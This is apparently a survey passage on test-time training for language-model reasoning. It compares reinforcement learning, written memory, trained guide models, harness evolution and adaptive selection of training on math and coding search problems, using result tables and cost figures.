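Training can improve a model's typical attempt, measured by pass@1, without widening the range of problems it can solve, measured by pass@k for large $k$. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on large problem sets.

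*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the best-known negative result. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original model still solved more problems when given enough samples. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

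Other experiments contradict these findings. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on LiveCodeBench, where a lucky guess is unlikely. The trained model was ahead by about 10% at every number of samples up to 1,024. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the outcome depends on the task and model size. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version when both drew enough samples, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. On logic puzzles that are probably rare in pretraining data, training expanded the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

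The 29 word problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards are also relevant to this dispute. The model could already solve every one of them within 64 samples before the training, so solving them was not a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that much of the early gain from training came from learning the answer format. Over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under a lenient grader that ignores format, so the model also made a real but modest gain in reasoning.

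Training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but often it only makes good answers more frequent. How much this helps at test time depends on the checker. With an exact checker, one correct solution is enough, and the system keeps it even if its later attempts become less varied. Without a checker, the system has to submit an answer it cannot verify, so its success depends on how often it produces good answers. This fits the self-play results, where training helped most when nothing could filter the attempts.

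*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) argues that standard training treats the model as if it would answer only once, which can remove the variety that a search needs. It proposes a training objective that matches how the system will use the samples, such as taking the best of $N$ attempts. TTT-Discover's entropic objective has the same rationale.

Training can make a model worse when the method doesn't suit the problem. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) compares a small amount of test-time training with plain sampling on code-writing tasks that require correct, fast programs. A single random sample from the fixed model succeeded on 53.3% of tasks, and the best of 16 on 99.9%. Test-time training reached 30.6%. Its results peaked after one or two updates and then declined, because the updates favoured whatever had worked first, which was usually mediocre. The comparison shows that a few updates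 on early successes can do damage, but it is a poor test of whether training can extend a search, since 16 samples already solved nearly everything.

### Written memory in place of weight updates

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026) is the most direct test of whether a method that needs less compute can replace training. It takes the search systems of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve and replaces their weight updates with a written memory, while keeping the same rules for choosing starting points, storing solutions and scoring them.

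The memory has two parts, both empty at the start. One holds practical guidelines. After every two search steps, the model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and writes up to three short lessons. One lesson is that a particular random-number function does not accept a data-type argument, so the program should convert the result afterwards. The system keeps at most 24 lessons and drops any that has not come up again for 20 steps.

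The other part holds strategies. Whenever a new program scores higher than the one it started from, the model compares the two and notes the idea behind the improvement. In one case, the quantity to be minimised had its maximum at several positions. The old program used the gradient for only one of them, while the better program averaged the gradients for all of them. The system groups notes that share an idea. For each new starting program, the model picks a strategy and writes an instruction for applying it. The model writes half of the new candidates using this instruction and the other half using only the guidelines, so that the search can still find ideas outside its memory.

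The table compares the same search with this memory, with weight updates, and with neither. The third autocorrelation problem allows functions with negative values. The goal of the determinant problem is to find a 29-by-29 matrix of ones and minus ones with the largest possible determinant.

| Problem | Search system and model | Neither | Weight updates | Written memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős bound (lower is better) | TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
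| First autocorrelation (lower) | TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Erdős bound (lower) | TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
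| Second autocorrelation (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8B model | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower) | ThetaEvolve, 8B model | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| Determinant (higher) | ThetaEvolve, 8B model | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

Memory has the best score in every row. With the 120-billion-parameter model, weight updates also clearly beat the search that used neither memory nor weight updates. With the 8-billion-parameter models, weight updates add almost nothing on the first autocorrelation problem in TTT-Discover and the second in ThetaEvolve, where the search without them did very slightly better.

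On the three problems with Qwen3-8B, memory also used 83% to 85% fewer operations than training and took 48% to 58% less time, not counting the time for scoring. These figures include the extra calls for writing and reading the memory. Operations and time were not measured for the larger model, which produced the best bounds.

The scores are less reliable than the costs. The scores for weight updates come from the original papers, while those in the other two columns come from new runs, which used different serving software for gpt-oss-120b. The experiment matched the number of candidates, at 25,600, but the memory method required additional model calls. There is also little evidence of how much scores vary between runs. In the TTT-Discover experiments, independent samples from gpt-oss-120b had given a better Erdős bound (0.380906) than the new search with reuse (0.380945). These two fixed-model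 results differ by 0.000039, almost three times the gap between memory and weight updates with the same model.

Whether memory is better than training therefore remains open, but the results make it hard to argue that training is necessary on these problems. Adding weight updates to the memory made results worse in the only test of the combination, although the two might be expected to work best together, with notes for explicit lessons and weights for habits that are hard to put into words. With Qwen3-8B, the Erdős bound worsened from 0.380927 to 0.380944, and the second autocorrelation bound worsened from 0.949248 to 0.944141, which is below the score with neither memory nor weight updates.

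It is less clear which part of the memory produces the gain. With gpt-oss-120b on Erdős's problem, either part alone gave nearly the full gain, but on the first autocorrelation problem, either part alone gave almost none of the gain from using both. Each setting was run only once, so some of this may be due to chance.

### Training a small guide for a large fixed model

Another way to lower the cost is to train a small model to guide a large one whose weights stay fixed. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Guidance-TTT, which takes its rule for choosing starting points and its training objective from TTT-Discover. A guide model with 8 billion parameters reads a summary of an earlier solution and its score, then proposes a change in a few sentences. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, writes the new program. Guidance-TTT then uses the new program's score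 to train only the guide.

Jiang and colleagues' main test is a packing problem where a program must fit irregular pieces into as small an area as possible. The score is the packing density, from 0 to 100. They also tested the TriMul kernel. They compared the trained guide with the same guide held fixed, giving both the same number of rollouts.

| Setting | Packing (higher is better) | TriMul, microseconds (lower) |
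|---|---|---|
| Trained guide, fixed GLM-5.2 | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Fixed guide, fixed GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained guide that also sees a second solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| 8B model trained to write the programs itself | 41.63 | 9,665 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for weight updates in this section. The models, the division of labour and the rollouts are the same with and without training, and training an 8-billion-parameter guide should add little to the compute needed to run a much larger model. Training raised the packing score by seven points, past the best human result of 89.10, but saved only 2.5% on the kernel.

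In the third row, showing the guide a summary of a second earlier solution lowered the packing score by almost ten points, and on the kernel it saved about twice as much time as training did. If a small change to the prompt can move a score that far, a seven-point difference between single scores needs repeated runs to confirm it. The last row is weak evidence about training itself, because in that setting an 8-billion-parameter model has to do the programming that GLM-5.2 does in the others.

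Jiang and colleagues also compared costs on the packing problem, this time with gpt-oss-120b writing the programs. Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 for about $120. TTT-Discover, which trains the 120-billion-parameter model itself, scored 83.72 for about $283. Guidance-TTT cost more per sample (about three cents, compared with about one cent for TTT-Discover) but less overall, because it drew 3,840 samples rather than 25,600. The comparison doesn't show what TTT-Discover would have scored if it had stopped at $120.

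### Changing the program around the model

In *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a trained model called the proposer guides the search by writing a complete harness rather than only suggesting the next change. The harness includes instructions, reusable procedures, new software tools and rules for when to restart. On a circle-packing problem, for instance, the proposer might write a tool that checks for overlaps. A second model, the executor, has fixed weights and uses the harness to search for solutions. The best solution found under each harness determines the proposer's reward.

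Ma and colleagues tested whether the reward helps most when used to update the executor's weights, the proposer's weights or only the text in the proposer's prompt. Each method started from the same model and used 320 rollouts on Erdős's problem and the second autocorrelation problem. After 128 rollouts, updating the proposer's weights had reached 1.00 and 0.90 respectively on a normalised scale, while updating its prompt had reached 0.34 and 0.41. Updating the executor's weights had reached 0.26 on the second autocorrelation problem and was still below the chart's range on Erdős's.

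The executor-training run even had an advantage, because it used all its rollouts for solutions, while the other two used half of theirs to write harnesses. But 320 rollouts is a tiny fraction of the number TTT-Discover usually uses, and reinforcement learning on a large output may need more data. Each result comes from a single run, and matching the number of rollouts again leaves out the computation used for training.

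Training the proposer scored higher than revising harnesses through the prompt on 11 of 13 tasks, tied on one and lost on one. This is weak evidence against written memory, because the prompt-based version performed poorly. Its bound on Erdős's problem was 0.3958, worse than the human record from 1996, whereas a fixed 8-billion-parameter model with the two-part memory had reached 0.380927. The two experiments used different budgets and starting solutions, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that methods that keep notes in the prompt vary widely in quality. Ma and colleagues also scale the reward by the distance to the best published score, which gives the trained proposer a little information that would not be available for a problem without a known record.

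A harness has a practical advantage over an adapter because other models can use it. When Ma and colleagues gave five other models the harnesses written for a 9-billion-parameter executor, average scores over 11 tasks rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points.

*TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the harness without training anything. Its system, Test-Time Harness Evolution, works in batches of ten unlabelled questions. It answers each batch with the current harness and records every step. Three copies of the model then read the records and each rewrite the harness, one cautiously, one more freely and one looking for weaknesses. After three rounds, the model chooses a version, submits that version's answers and carries the harness over to the next batch. The system gets no feedback on which answers were correct.

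On 50 questions that ask for a database query, the original harness answered 12% correctly. Running it ten times and voting on the results raised this to 16%, while the evolving harness reached 50%. In the improved version, the model looks up how values are spelled in the database before it writes a query, works out what shape the answer should have, and retries when the result doesn't match. A single rewrite of the harness by one copy of the model raised accuracy to 46%.

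However, the vote was unlikely to do well here, because Nie and colleagues chose the questions from those the original harness repeatedly got wrong, and a vote mostly returns a method's usual answer. The vote's ten runs match the number of times the evolving harness was run, but the comparison leaves out the computation used for rewriting and judging. The result still matters to the case for training, because a change of procedure fixed a large set of failures that more sampling did not, with the same weights.

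Some of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong harness. Using the best available harness for each batch would have raised accuracy to 64%, or seven more correct answers, but the model had no known answers to check against and sometimes chose a worse harness. Weight updates based on the same unreliable evidence would have the same problem.

### Deciding when adaptation is worth its cost

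No method of test-time training helps on every problem, so a system that could predict where it helps would save computation and avoid harmful updates. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) uses expected error to analyse when an update does better than leaving the examples in the prompt, how many steps to take and which parameters to change. It proves that choosing the number of steps from evidence in the prompt has a statistical guarantee and limits overfitting.

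*SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions are worth using in majority-vote training before generating dozens of samples for each. It first uses a separate set of labelled questions to find a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The model then answers each target question once, and the system measures how closely its activations align with that direction. The system skips questions with high values, which the model can probably already solve, and those with low values, where the majority vote is likely to be wrong. It trains on the 35% of questions between the 25th and 60th percentiles.

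When Qwen3-8B always chose its most probable token, this gave 13 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024, compared with 11 after training on every question. Average accuracy over 16 random samples per question is a more reliable measure, and it was slightly lower, at 38.8% compared with 40.4%. By that measure, training on the selected questions was 0.6 to 3.8 points worse than training on all of them on each of six benchmarks, but better than training on a random 35% of the questions on four of the six. The method therefore loses a little accuracy but avoids about two-thirds of the sampling, and its selection is only somewhat better than random selection.

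Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, let the model itself decide. For each query in a stream, it can answer directly, load an adapter from an earlier query, or train a new one with any of five methods, including majority voting and training on demonstration pairs. Lu and Kankanhalli trained this decision-making on questions with known answers, using the reward

$$R = (U - U_0) - \lambda\,(C - C_0),$$

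less a small penalty for invalid actions. Here $U$ is the score of the final answer and $C$ the cost of reaching it, $U_0$ and $C_0$ are the same quantities for a direct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the price of computation. In the experiments that charge for adaptation, the cost grows with the logarithm of the computation. If training an adapter takes as much computation as 999 direct answers and $\lambda = 0.1$, the charge is $0.1 \times \log_{10} 1000 = 0.3$. Training then pays only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points, unless later queries can share the adapter.

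On 176 test queries from eight domains, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% with direct answers and 51.0% when it chose its own adaptations. Always using majority-vote training gave 33.5%. Always using SEAL, a method that learns from a supplied document, gave 24.8%, because it raised the score by 43 points on questions about a passage but lowered it by 37 points in mathematics. Across three runs, the model's learned choices corrected 141 wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong. A moderate penalty for computation reduced the computation used for adaptation by about 30% and slightly raised the average score, so without the penalty the model had trained more often than was useful.

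Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately filled the benchmark with queries that some form of test-time training had already improved, so ordinary queries would probably benefit less. Their baseline is a single direct answer, while adaptation could use hundreds of times as much computation. The model could not use that computation for more samples, a vote or written notes instead. The policy learned when training beats a direct answer, which is an easier test than beating a fixed-model search that uses the same amount of computation.
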